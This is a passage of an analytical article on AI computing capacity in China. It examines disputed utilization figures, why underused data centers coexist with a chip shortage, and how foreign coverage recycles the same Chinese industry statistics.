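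The 3.8 billion figure may count only computing that owners offer through public exchanges. 中国信息通信研究院's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), CAICT's report on AI computing services, doesn't contain the figure, but it describes the card-hour as a standard unit for trading on platforms that pool computing from many owners. It also says that the national platform has brought together more than 100 EFLOPS. At the A100's speed, 434,000 chips would provide 135 EFLOPS, which is roughly consistent with that total. 赛格大道's term, 共算量, would literally mean "shared computing", which fits this reading, but it may be a typo for 供算量 ("computing supplied"), which differs in pinyin only by tone.

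If that is right, 36.8% is likely to understate use across the country, because owners list spare capacity on an exchange and a company that keeps its chips busy has no reason to. 赛格大道 also reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said hardly a card in Alibaba Cloud's servers is idle. Wu has a commercial reason to say so, but his claim could be true even if the rate on the exchanges is low.

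Inspur's 30% figure is harder to judge without knowing how it was calculated. It could mean that chips are busy 30% of the time, which would be poor, or that they reach 30% of their rated speed while working, which wouldn't be unusual. Meta reported that its H100s reached 38 to 43% of rated speed while training Llama 3. Until the original calculation is found, the figure can't support a claim that 70% of China's AI chips stand unused.

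Better evidence probably exists inside the government. A national platform monitors 1.45 million P, about 59% of the data administration's total. IT之家 reports a talk in which Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that 70% of the country's computing resources are in a database that shows how each center is running in real time. An average from either system would be far more useful than the numbers now in circulation. Even these systems have limits, since 央视新闻's *不只规模扩容 我国算力产业迎来绿色、协同、全链条升级* (2026) reports that many resources are still isolated and that the arrangements for using computing across provinces are immature.

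### Why idle centers and a chip shortage coexist

Demand for AI computing in China grew by 417% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while supply grew by 128%, according to CAICT figures that 钛媒体 quotes. These growth rates alone can't show a shortage. If demand started at 1.4 billion card-hours and supply at 3.8 billion, as in the disputed figures for 2025, growth at those rates would bring demand to 7.2 billion and supply to 8.7 billion. There would still be a surplus, though a much smaller one.

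This is largely because customers can't substitute one center's chips for another's. Size matters most for training large models. 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) says that training a large base model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips, while centers of around 100 P can train or adapt small models and run finished ones. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips in June 2026. If there really are over 500 centers, about nine in ten are too small for the customers with the biggest budgets.

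Software differences can also leave capacity unused. According to CAICT's 2026 report, a company that moves a model from one manufacturer's chips to another's may have to rewrite a lot of code. A developer whose model runs on Nvidia chips may therefore ignore a half-empty center with cheaper Chinese ones. The report also predicts that running models will overtake training them as the main source of demand, which would favor centers near users.

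The chip shortage can leave racks empty, because an operator can finish a hall and then wait months for the chips to fill it. 赛格大道 estimates 2026 demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million or more, against 2.6 million from SMIC, a gap of about 40%. Large companies also rent better chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, because export controls limit which chips they can bring into China but have so far not restricted remote use.

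Local governments have kept building partly because of how their superiors judge them. 赛格大道 argues that officials get credit for investment, rack numbers and petaflops, whereas companies care about card-hours sold and the cost of producing an answer. The article describes a western park that used less than half of its computing power over a year and had filled less than 20% of a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips. It calls the park typical but doesn't name it or say how many others it looked at. CAICT's 2025 report is more cautious and more convincing. It finds that use varies widely between centers and says those led by local governments and state companies have the most room to improve.

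Those who see the surplus as temporary can point to fast growth in use. According to data administration figures in CAICT's 2026 report, AI models in China processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. 交银国际 puts 2023 contract rates at typical rented data centers at 60 to 80% in the west and 50 to 80% in the east, so western sites weren't obviously emptier. The brokerage recommends shares in data-center operators, which is a reason for some caution, but it warns that AI training sites in smaller cities may struggle to find new tenants when their first leases end.

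Growing demand will probably fill large new sites that are waiting for chips or customers, as the optimists expect. It is less likely to fill a small center with old chips and awkward software, because those chips lose value every year and new customers can choose newer ones. A report of low occupancy is therefore much more worrying three years after a center opens than three months after.

### Foreign reports that use Chinese industry figures

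English-language coverage often just repeats Chinese figures, which can look like confirmation. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's new AI data centers were unused. The magazine took its count of more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024 from KZ Consulting (科智咨询), a Chinese market research company, and its count of at least 150 finished centers from CIDC, the association committee that hosts China IDC Circle's conference. The claim that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused came from two Chinese news outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr.

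The magazine's interviews with people in the industry are separate evidence, but the counts can't independently confirm a China IDC Circle story that uses CIDC's numbers. KZ Consulting's figures need the same care. If the company register shows that KZ Consulting and the portal have common owners, or if both rely on the same survey, their matching figures count as only one source.

The number 500 is also easy to misuse. In the 2025 article it refers to projects announced over two years, and in 赛格大道's it refers to centers operating in June 2026. Someone who compares the two could conclude that every announced project had opened, or that nobody had built anything since.
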